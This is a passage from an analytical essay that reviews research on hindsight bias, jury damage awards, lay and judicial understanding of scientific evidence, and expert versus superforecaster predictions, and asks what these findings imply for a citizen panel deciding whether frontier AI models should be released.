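Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, then obtained more detailed data from Hastie. Only half of the citizens had answered in the role of jurors. The rest had answered as ordinary citizens, and hindsight affected them much more.

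| Group | Against railroad, before | Against railroad, after | Estimated chance of serious accident, before | Estimated chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens as citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Whether judges look less biased than mock jurors depends on how the bias is measured. Hindsight raised the mock jurors' estimate of the accident's probability by 19 percentage points and the judges' by 16. In relative terms, the judges' estimate rose more, by 80% compared with 51% for the mock jurors. A common compromise is to compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hindsight multiplied the odds of an accident by about 2.2 for both groups. It multiplied the odds of a verdict against the railroad by 2.5 for mock jurors and 1.9 for judges. With so few judges,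 that difference could easily be due to chance.

The two versions of the story differed in more than the accident. People who decided beforehand read that derailments usually do little damage and that a train often has only one tank car of detergent, the cargo most likely to harm the river. People who decided afterwards read instead that detergent had devastated a trout hatchery and that the railroad's negligence was already established. Some of the apparent hindsight bias may therefore be a sensible response to different information.

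In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, Hastie and Viscusi (2002) reply that judges and citizens read the same materials, so flaws in the materials cannot explain why the two groups differed. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but the flaws could still have distorted the size of the difference. The reply also does not answer the complaint that the judges had signed up for a course in law and economics, which may have attracted judges friendlier to business than most. Nobody in the experiment deliberated, though Hastie and Viscusi cite research suggesting that discussion would not have removed the bias.

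Hindsight is also sometimes useful. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, Lempert notes, people had better grounds for estimating the risk of a cold-weather launch than they had before. It would be unfair to blame NASA's managers for lacking that knowledge, but foolish to ignore it when planning the next launch. Similarly, a panel deciding whether to withdraw a model after a serious incident should use everything the incident revealed. But if it is deciding whether the company was reckless to release the model, it should try to disregard most of that information.

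A deployment decision comes before any accident, so the "before" figures are the most relevant to AI. The safety board's experts wanted the trains stopped, but 85% of the judges, 63% of the mock jurors and 71% of the other citizens would have let them run. Laypeople came closer to the subject experts than judges did, though most of them still overruled the experts. The study used one fictional railroad, and its materials played down the likely damage, but the results don't support the fear that laypeople would block everything risky.

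A more troubling result is that citizens ruled against the railroad 68% of the time when they learned that the accident had caused $24 million in damage, and 66% of the time when they learned that it had caused only $240,000. Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence holds that a company should take a precaution if the probability of an accident times the loss exceeds the precaution's cost. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. If the loss was $24 million, the repair was worthwhile if the probability of an accident was above 9.6% (2.3 / 24). If the loss was $240,000, the repair would have cost more than it saved even if an accident had been certain.

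Lempert suggests that jurors in the low-damage group may have thought such an accident could have been much worse, or may have wanted to punish carelessness whatever the damage. The judges never saw the low-damage version, so they might have responded to it the same way. But if a hundredfold change in the stakes barely affects people's answers, a panel deciding about frontier models would probably need someone to show it the size of each possible harm alongside the benefits.

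### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

Some jury awards look arbitrary even to people who trust juries' sense of right and wrong. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, another study with Exxon funding, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) tried to find out why. They recruited 899 registered voters in Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short cases in which a product had injured a customer. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely the company should be punished, on the same scale, and a third named a sum in punitive damages.

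People from different demographic groups ranked the cases in almost the same order by how much punishment each deserved. The median correlation between groups was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Women were slightly more severe than men but ranked the cases in the same order.

The researchers tested how much a verdict would depend on who was on the jury. They simulated juries by drawing twelve responses at random and taking the middle one. They did this for every case, repeated it with new juries, and correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. In one case against a large company, the typical jury awarded $2 million, but plausible awards ranged from $500,000 to $15 million.

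The researchers call the problem "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point for a scale. In a laboratory test of loudness, for example, the experimenter may play a tone and tell people to call it 10. Without a modulus, two listeners can agree on which tones are louder while one uses numbers ten times as large as the other's. Jurors who set punitive damages have no modulus, and the dollar scale has no upper limit.

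Sunstein and colleagues found that the simulated juries' punishment ratings predicted the whole sample's typical dollar awards better than the juries' own dollar awards did (0.77 against 0.69). They suggest that a jury could rate the conduct, or place it among a set of model cases, and the court could then convert the rating into dollars with a formula based on a population survey.

The agreement is probably less impressive than 0.99 sounds. The cases ranged from conduct that deserved almost no punishment to conduct that deserved a lot, and people agree more easily on how to rank very different cases. All the cases concerned faulty products, and the researchers did not assume that people would agree as well about other subjects, such as racial discrimination. People who saw a case on its own also tended to rate it near the middle of the scale. A panel judging a single AI model with nothing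 to compare it to might do the same.

Deliberation makes juries' dollar awards even less reliable. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade compared jurors' individual judgments with the verdicts they reached together. Discussion made dollar awards more erratic and also higher, an effect they named the severity shift. They explain the increase by arguing that people who favor a higher award have a rhetorical advantage over those who favor a lower one. When juries instead rated conduct on a punishment scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Feigenson, reviewing a book of about twenty experiments by members of this group, lists larger and more variable awards after deliberation among its main findings.

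The same gap between judgments and dollar amounts appears in general damages, which are meant to compensate for injuries without a market price, such as pain and disfigurement, rather than to punish. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* (Wissler, Hart and Saks, 1999) compared jurors with judges and lawyers, and found that people agree more about how severe an injury is than about how much money should compensate for it. It also cites Kalven and Zeisel's civil survey, in which juries that found a defendant liable awarded on average 20% more than the judge would have. That difference is modest compared with the spread among juries in the Texas experiment.

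Hans (2014), in *Jury Damage Awards as Community Judgments*, argues that community values shape awards of every kind, from compensation for car accidents to punitive damages against large corporations. She objects to treating the dollar figure as noise around a moral judgment. But if two juries from the same community would award $500,000 and $15 million for the same conduct, it is hard to say which award expresses the community's values.

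### Awards in real courts

In experiments, different people decide the same case, but nobody has to pay. Court records involve real money, but the decisions are harder to compare because judges and juries decide different cases.

In *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues (2002) found no substantial difference between judges and juries in real awards. In a later study of the same name, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues examined thousands of trials from 1992, 1996 and 2001 and found that judges and juries set punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensatory damages.

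Hersch and Viscusi dispute this in *Punitive Damages* (2002). Using the 1996 records, they found that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages, and that juries awarded larger amounts. They also found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, and juries made 95% of them.

The 95% figure means little unless we know what share of such cases juries heard. If juries decided 95% of the trials in which a company could lose that much, the figure would be the same even if judges and juries behaved identically. The way researchers measure awards also matters. Studies of ratios often use logarithms, which treat the step from $10,000 to $100,000 as equal to the step from $10 million to $100 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards look fairly orderly on that scale, but add that defendants "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A few enormous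 awards barely change an average of logarithms, though they may be what companies fear most.

The hardest problem in comparing juries with judges is that they decide different cases. In most American damages suits either side can insist on a jury, so a judge decides alone only if neither side wants one. A plaintiff with shocking evidence will usually want a jury, so juries would award punitive damages more often even if judges would have done the same in those cases. The difference in cases can also hide a real difference between juries and judges. If companies expect juries to be harsher, they may settle their worst cases before trial, and juries will seem no harsher than judges because the remaining cases are milder. Researchers can adjust for the type of case and the size of the loss, but court records do not show how shocking the evidence was.

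Eisenberg later found a difference himself. Horvitz & Levy's *Research confirms that juries award higher amounts of punitive damages* (2011), a law firm's note, describes a paper in which he and Michael Heise report higher ratios in jury trials than in bench trials in data from 2005. They doubted that judges' knowledge of the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages explained the difference. On balance, juries probably do award somewhat more than judges in some kinds of case, but we can't tell from the records how much of this comes from the jurors and how much from the cases.

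### Which questions to ask laypeople

These disputes matter less for a panel that doesn't have to set a sum of money. Laypeople look most reliable when they compare one company's conduct with another's or use a scale with fixed ends, and least reliable when they must come up with a number without a reference point. A citizen panel on AI could rank possible harms by how unacceptable they are, or choose among releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to selected partners, and holding it back until it passes a test.

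Asking the panel for the highest acceptable yearly probability of a catastrophe would be riskier. Although probabilities only run from zero to one, one in a thousand and one in a million are both close to zero, and people who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible could easily give answers that differ a thousandfold. If the panel had to give such a number, it would need reference points, such as the risks that regulators accept from dams or nuclear power stations.

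Limiting the possible answers can also help. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, found that state caps on punitive damages reduced the size of awards but did not affect whether courts made them. But whoever sets a cap or writes the list of options makes part of the decision, and a company that drafted the options for its own model could leave out the one it feared. The case for stated options is also partly inferred from rating scales, since none of these experiments compared a list of release conditions with an open question. Citizens in the railroad experiment chose between only two verdicts, yet a hundredfold difference in the damage hardly changed their choices.

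## Can laypeople follow technical evidence, and can judges?

To rank harms or choose among release options, a panel has to understand the results of tests on a model. Juries face a similar problem when scientists disagree in court. In American lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, experts argued about rodent experiments, cancer statistics and pooled analyses of many studies, and different juries reached opposite verdicts. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) quotes Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two experts when they needed experts because they lacked the knowledge themselves. The question also applies to a judge with no scientific training.

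### The hairs in the sweatshirt

Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, tested jurors' understanding with 480 people who had answered a jury summons in Delaware. The participants formed 60 juries of eight, and each jury watched a videotaped trial based on a Connecticut robbery case. The robber had dropped a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and the hairs' mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in a maternal line normally shares it, and unrelated people sometimes do too. A match can therefore narrow a list of suspects but, unlike a match of ordinary nuclear DNA, cannot single out one person.

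The jurors did well on the basics. Before deliberating, 89% knew that nuclear DNA identifies people better than mitochondrial DNA does, and 84% knew that mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents, which rose to 89% after deliberation. During the trial, the defendant mentioned a half-brother who lived nearby and had a different mother. No lawyer or expert explained that having a different mother ruled him out as the source of the hairs, but 90% of jurors understood this after deliberating. When jurors defined mitochondrial DNA in their own words, 82% wrote at least one correct statement and 19% made at least one error.

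The point the experts disagreed on was harder. The prosecution's expert said that the match excluded 99.98% of white men and left about 6 possible sources in the area. The defence expert put the figure at 99.80%, which left 57. She said analysts should also count men whose DNA nearly matches, because of heteroplasmy, a condition in which one person carries slightly different versions of this DNA. Two hairs from the same head can then differ at one position. The prosecutor replied that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because nobody had shown that the defendant had it. This was wrong, because the dispute was about how many other men could have left the hairs.

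About two-thirds of jurors rejected the prosecutor's claim after deliberating. That may overstate how many understood it, since people who guess at a true-or-false question are right half the time. If k is the share who knew the answer and everyone else guessed, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 2/3

and k is only one third. Jurors could also answer "don't know", so the real share was probably higher. But the recordings show jurors in several groups accepting the prosecutor's argument and setting the defence expert's objection aside.

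The prosecutor also argued that because only 0.02% of white men could have left the hairs, there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. Some jurors accepted this, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005). But 0.02% of the 29,000 men in the area is about 6 men. If the hairs were the only evidence, each of the 6 would be about equally likely to have left them, so the chance that the defendant did would be about one in six, or one in 57 by the defence expert's count. Other evidence, such as the scar that a bank teller saw on the robber's cheek, would have to raise that chance.

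Other jurors made the opposite mistake and agreed with the defence lawyer that the DNA was worthless because other men matched, even though it cut the number of suspects from 29,000 to 57. A companion paper, also called *Science in the Jury Box*, found that errors favouring the defence were more common than errors favouring the prosecution. At least in this case, jurors seem to have been more likely to give the DNA too little weight than to be overwhelmed by an impressive number, which is what critics fear. A quarter of the jurors also thought the samples had probably been contaminated, though neither side had suggested it.

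Deliberation helped overall. Jurors with less formal education understood less beforehand, and Hans reports that they gained the most from it.

### Real juries on film

In *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues studied real juries. Arizona's Supreme Court let them film the deliberations in 50 civil trials to learn how its jury reforms were working. Only the researchers could watch the tapes, and 95% of the jurors agreed to take part, according to the American Bar Foundation (2007).

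Arizona lets jurors put written questions to witnesses. Over the 50 trials, jurors asked experts 257 questions. A third were about causation, and others probed the basis of the expert's conclusions. Only 5.8% (about 15) concerned credentials or experience, which jurors might ask about if they couldn't follow the expert and fell back on surface cues, such as where the expert studied. On the tapes, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

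This is good evidence that real jurors engage with what experts say, but weaker evidence that they understand it, because a juror can ask a sensible question and still misunderstand the answer. There were only about five questions per trial, so most of them may have come from the one or two jurors who followed the testimony best.

Lempert, who criticised the railroad experiment, also reviewed the verdicts in 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had examined in depth, on subjects including trade secrets, groundwater pollution, asbestos and junk bonds. He rated 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In the trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet all but one favoured a sensible outcome, because a fair decision did not require a chemist's understanding.

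Lempert blamed the two poor verdicts mostly on the professionals. In the asbestos trial, the plaintiffs' expert said that asbestosis gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that it varies from person to person. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. In the pollution case, the jury asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant, got a confusing answer and contradicted itself. These explanations are plausible, but "defensible" is one scholar's judgment about 13 trials that weren't a random sample. And a jury that depends on the lawyers to correct a misleading expert will go wrong whenever the lawyers don't.

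### Flaws planted in a study

Experimenters can avoid arguing about which verdicts are defensible by writing the evidence themselves. They describe a sound study to some mock jurors and a flawed version to others, then check whether the flaw makes any difference. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews three decades of this work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

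In several experiments by Kovera and Bradley McAuliff, jurors failed to notice three basic flaws in scientific studies. The first was a missing control group, so nobody could tell what would have happened without the treatment. The second was a confound, another difference between the groups that might explain the result. The third was a researcher who knew which result to hope for and might have influenced the participants. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010), 223 jury-eligible adults did slightly better. They gave a study lower marks when it lacked a control group, but not when it had either of the other flaws.

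Pointing out the flaw does not always help. Cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not when a test measured the wrong thing or gave inconsistent results. An opposing expert tended to make jurors doubt both experts, including one whose study was sound. The exception was an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. Hans also describes a fingerprint experiment in which opposing experts were more effective when they gave a different reading of the same print than when they discussed methods and error rates in general.

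Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, but Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 juries of six. The students heard the case of a man who blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. One side's expert relied on a rat study with a control group, realistic doses and peer review, while the other side's expert relied on a study with none of these. Every jury heard lawyers attack the experts' credentials and pay, but only half heard a cross-examination that exposed the weak study's flaws. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating.

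| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Strong expert, before | Strong expert, after | Weak expert, before | Weak expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Also the study's flaws | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Even the students who had just heard a lawyer expose the flaws rated the two experts about equally at first, and clearly distinguished between them only after discussing the case. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation improved verdicts only when the cross-examination had covered the flaws, and that when it hadn't, students who were less inclined to think hard became slightly less accurate. But average scores on the study's 22-point accuracy scale rose by about 1.2 points whether or not the cross-examination had covered the flaws, so the contrast depends on the statistical model.

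Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger study supported. About six ran out of time, so roughly as many juries sided with the weak study as with the strong one. Yet 80% of the comments about the experts concerned the substance of their evidence, which suggests that serious discussion like that in Arizona does not guarantee the right answer. The experiment probably makes juries look somewhat worse than they are, because the jurors were students of about 19 who had half an hour. Also, when the strong study favoured the plaintiff, a jury could reasonably doubt that an experiment on rats proved what caused one man's cancer, and Salerno and colleagues would have scored that as a mistake.

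### Judges on the same questions

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before letting a jury hear it. Judges should consider, among other things, whether the underlying theory is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong, and how often the method gives a wrong answer.

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% a clear understanding of error rate. The survey is 25 years old, and it may understate judges' ability to recognise a bad study, since explaining a concept is harder.

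Judges did no better at recognising bad studies. Kovera and McAuliff gave judges a description of a psychologist's study for a sexual harassment case, and some versions contained planted flaws. The flaws did not affect whether the judges would admit the testimony. Lawyers who read the same materials did not notice the flaws either, and 95% said they would try to exclude the study whatever its quality. In a later experiment, judges tended to admit evidence from an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

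Judges do seem to have an advantage with evidence they see often. Koehler (2019) cites a survey in which the public's median estimate of the chance that a forensic examiner makes a mistake ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. These estimates are far too low. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, found that judges also underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than laypeople, lawyers or even some forensic practitioners do. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence. But experience can also teach judges to trust a method because other judges do. The 41 state judges interviewed for *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* relied heavily on the general reputation of each kind of forensic evidence.

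Scientific training might help more than legal training. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without doctorates, in samples of about 90. Participants read short criminal cases in which the defence cited a memory study. When the study had about 1,000 participants rather than about 10, confidence in it rose from 43 to 70 points out of 100 among people with doctorates, and from 53 to 68 among laypeople. Only those with doctorates put more trust in replications and in analyses that combined many studies. But the quality of the research did not affect either group's ratings of the suspect's guilt. People who can recognise good evidence may still fail to use it in their decisions, although a general finding about memory perhaps shouldn't count for much in a single case.

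### Are some cases too complex for a jury?

Some American lawyers want a "complexity exception" to the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases. A federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1980, in an antitrust case about Japanese electronics. It reasoned that due process entitles both sides to a rational decision, which a jury cannot give if it cannot understand the case. Another appeals court had rejected such an exception the year before, and the Supreme Court has never adopted one.

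In *Jury Ignorance and Political Ignorance*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin accepts that juries often perform fairly well, and better than voters, because each juror's vote matters and jurors must hear both sides. But he argues that ignorance and bias damage their decisions in unusually complex cases, including those with scientific evidence. Lerner (2025) reports in *The Survival of the Jury* that Benjamin Chew, the trial lawyer who represented the actor Johnny Depp, also thought juries less desirable in technical cases, though he praised them in cases about human relationships.

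Defenders of the jury reply that the alternative is usually a judge who is no better qualified. Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges studied science or technology as their main subject at college. In the Delaware sample, about one person in six had moderate or substantial work experience with mathematics or science. At that rate, the chance that a randomly drawn jury of twelve includes at least one such person is

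1 − (5/6)¹² ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Experience in insurance or nursing may not help with a dispute about chemistry, and the person who understands still has to persuade the others. But a judge sitting alone has nobody to ask in the deliberation room. Defenders also cite the similar agreement rates in simple and complex trials, though the 2000–2001 sample had few highly complex ones.

In my view, this reply works better against the claim that judges understand science than against the claim that they handle long cases better.

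A judge can spend months studying the documents, reread the transcript and question the experts directly. A judge also usually gives written reasons, which an appeal court can check for mistakes, while a jury normally gives only its verdict.

American patent law divides the work between judges and juries. A patent's claims define what the inventor owns, and in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) the Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, decide what the claims mean. Juries can still decide whether a rival product infringes them. The Court relied on judges' training in interpreting legal documents and on the need for a patent to mean the same thing in every court. It did not assume judges know more about the technology.

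England has argued about juries in complex fraud cases for forty years. In 1986 the Roskill Committee proposed replacing them with a judge and two lay members with relevant expertise. Parliament passed a law in 2003 that would have let judges try serious fraud alone, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012. Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts revived the idea in July 2025, and in December 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, announced plans for judge-only trials in especially technical and lengthy fraud cases. Opponents can reply that dishonesty is often the central question in a fraud trial, and that jurors can judge it without an accounting degree. That reply is weaker if the trial is so long that few people with jobs can serve on the jury.

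Courts can also add expertise without removing laypeople, though the resulting group is less representative. Hans, Diamond and colleagues note in *Judgment by Peers* (2024) that courts once commonly used special juries, whose members had more education or relevant training, and that Norway lets professional judges appoint expert lay judges in complex economic crime cases.

### Reading an AI evaluation

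A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as whether it can break into a network. None of the experiments described here used such an evaluation as evidence, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

Suppose a company reports that novices who used its model completed 30% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without a control group of novices who had only a search engine, nobody can tell how much the model helped. Jurors have sometimes noticed this kind of flaw, especially after a good cross-examination. A subtler problem is that a model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Evaluating that result requires knowing how often the test misses a dangerous ability. This is an error rate, a concept that only 4% of the surveyed judges clearly understood.

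A citizen panel would therefore need someone whose job is to look for such flaws and demonstrate them in the evaluation under review, since general warnings about testing seem to work less well. In the real Connecticut robbery trial, only the prosecution called a DNA expert. A panel that heard only from the company's own evaluators would be in the same position as that jury.

The studies of judges and lawyers give little reason to expect that a senior official without technical training would find the flaws unaided. But officials can consult permanent technical staff repeatedly over weeks, and a citizen panel would need similar help to do as well.

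## Do AI experts judge the risks of frontier AI better than other people?

AI evaluators have an obvious advantage at measuring what a model can do. But deciding whether to deploy it also requires forecasting what will happen after release, which depends on how criminals, companies and governments react. It is less clear that training in machine learning helps with that forecast.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes the same difficulty. Researchers are getting better at measuring how well AI systems do AI research, but they disagree about what the measurements imply, and about whether automating this research would transform the economy. METR therefore helped survey 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters".

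Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Comparing them with AI experts helps to show whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for judging AI risks, though most citizens chosen by lottery would have neither.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, METR's partner in that survey, had already run a much larger comparison. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields predicted threats to humanity. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

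Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the study used "reciprocal scoring" for distant questions. Participants also predicted the other forecasters' answers, and those who predicted these answers most accurately scored highest.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports separate median forecasts for the superforecasters and the roughly 30 AI experts. Catastrophe means AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

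| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

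The experts were not a random sample of their professions. Readers who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the tournament, noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may partly reflect who joined the tournament and stayed in it. But people may also study a danger because they have good reasons to think it is real.

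### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since been able to score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a participant at about the 3rd percentile.

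This is good evidence that some kind of expertise improves forecasts, but not that subject knowledge improves them more than forecasting skill does. It also doesn't show how well a citizen panel would do after weeks of briefing, because the public group had not gone through the tournament's months of research and argument. The winners' performance was also modest, since individual participants failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

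AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

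The AI experts may have done better because they were optimistic about the technology they study, rather than because they knew more about it, since AI advanced faster than anyone expected. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their field moved more slowly and they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50.

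### Arguments and events

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how it brought together 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

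The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Very little of their disagreement was therefore about something that an evaluator could soon measure.

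Much of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group was about which starting point to reason from. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Their forecasts were closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%.

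Events seem to have brought the views of experts and superforecasters closer together more than debate did. Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

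The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) shows that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Superforecasters now expect some developments sooner than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Here the term means affordable AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The table adds other answers from that survey and the next one, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

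| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public in the LEAP panel is less worried about a major accident than the experts are, and also less hopeful about AI overall, which doesn't fit the common picture of frightened laypeople and calm specialists. LEAP drew its public group largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research and reweighted it to match the population, so the group may differ from people drawn by lot.

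AI progress has continued to surprise forecasters, and experts have not always predicted it better than the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, and the answers from superforecasters and the public were similar. One expert wrote that current AI could not do such creative work "at all". In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

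In another forecast, the wording of the question determined whether an event counted. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The institute did not count this order as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

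### AI staff, researchers and the public

Anthropic's employees expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 of them with 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

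The employees may know more, since they work with new models every day. But they also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and they profit if it comes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later suggests that they were closer to the truth.

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. This suggests that members of the public who accepted the staff's forecast of AI's future capabilities would reach similar conclusions about unemployment.

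Researchers' estimates of AI risk vary widely with the survey question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, an unusually strict definition that probably explains much of the difference. But someone briefing a citizen panel could present either number as the experts' view.

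Experts and the public also worry about different things. The experts in the MIT study expected the most severe harms from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. Neither list is wrong, because ranking harms depends on values as well as forecasts.

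### When a group knows more than its members

The comparisons so far mostly concern typical individuals, but a panel decides as a group. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. His jury theorem applies to a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Each of n people (an odd number) is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

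P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If 11 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further.

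AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, but most forecasters in 2022 had put the chance of that below 50%. If either the experts or the superforecasters had voted on whether it would happen, the majority would almost certainly have said no.

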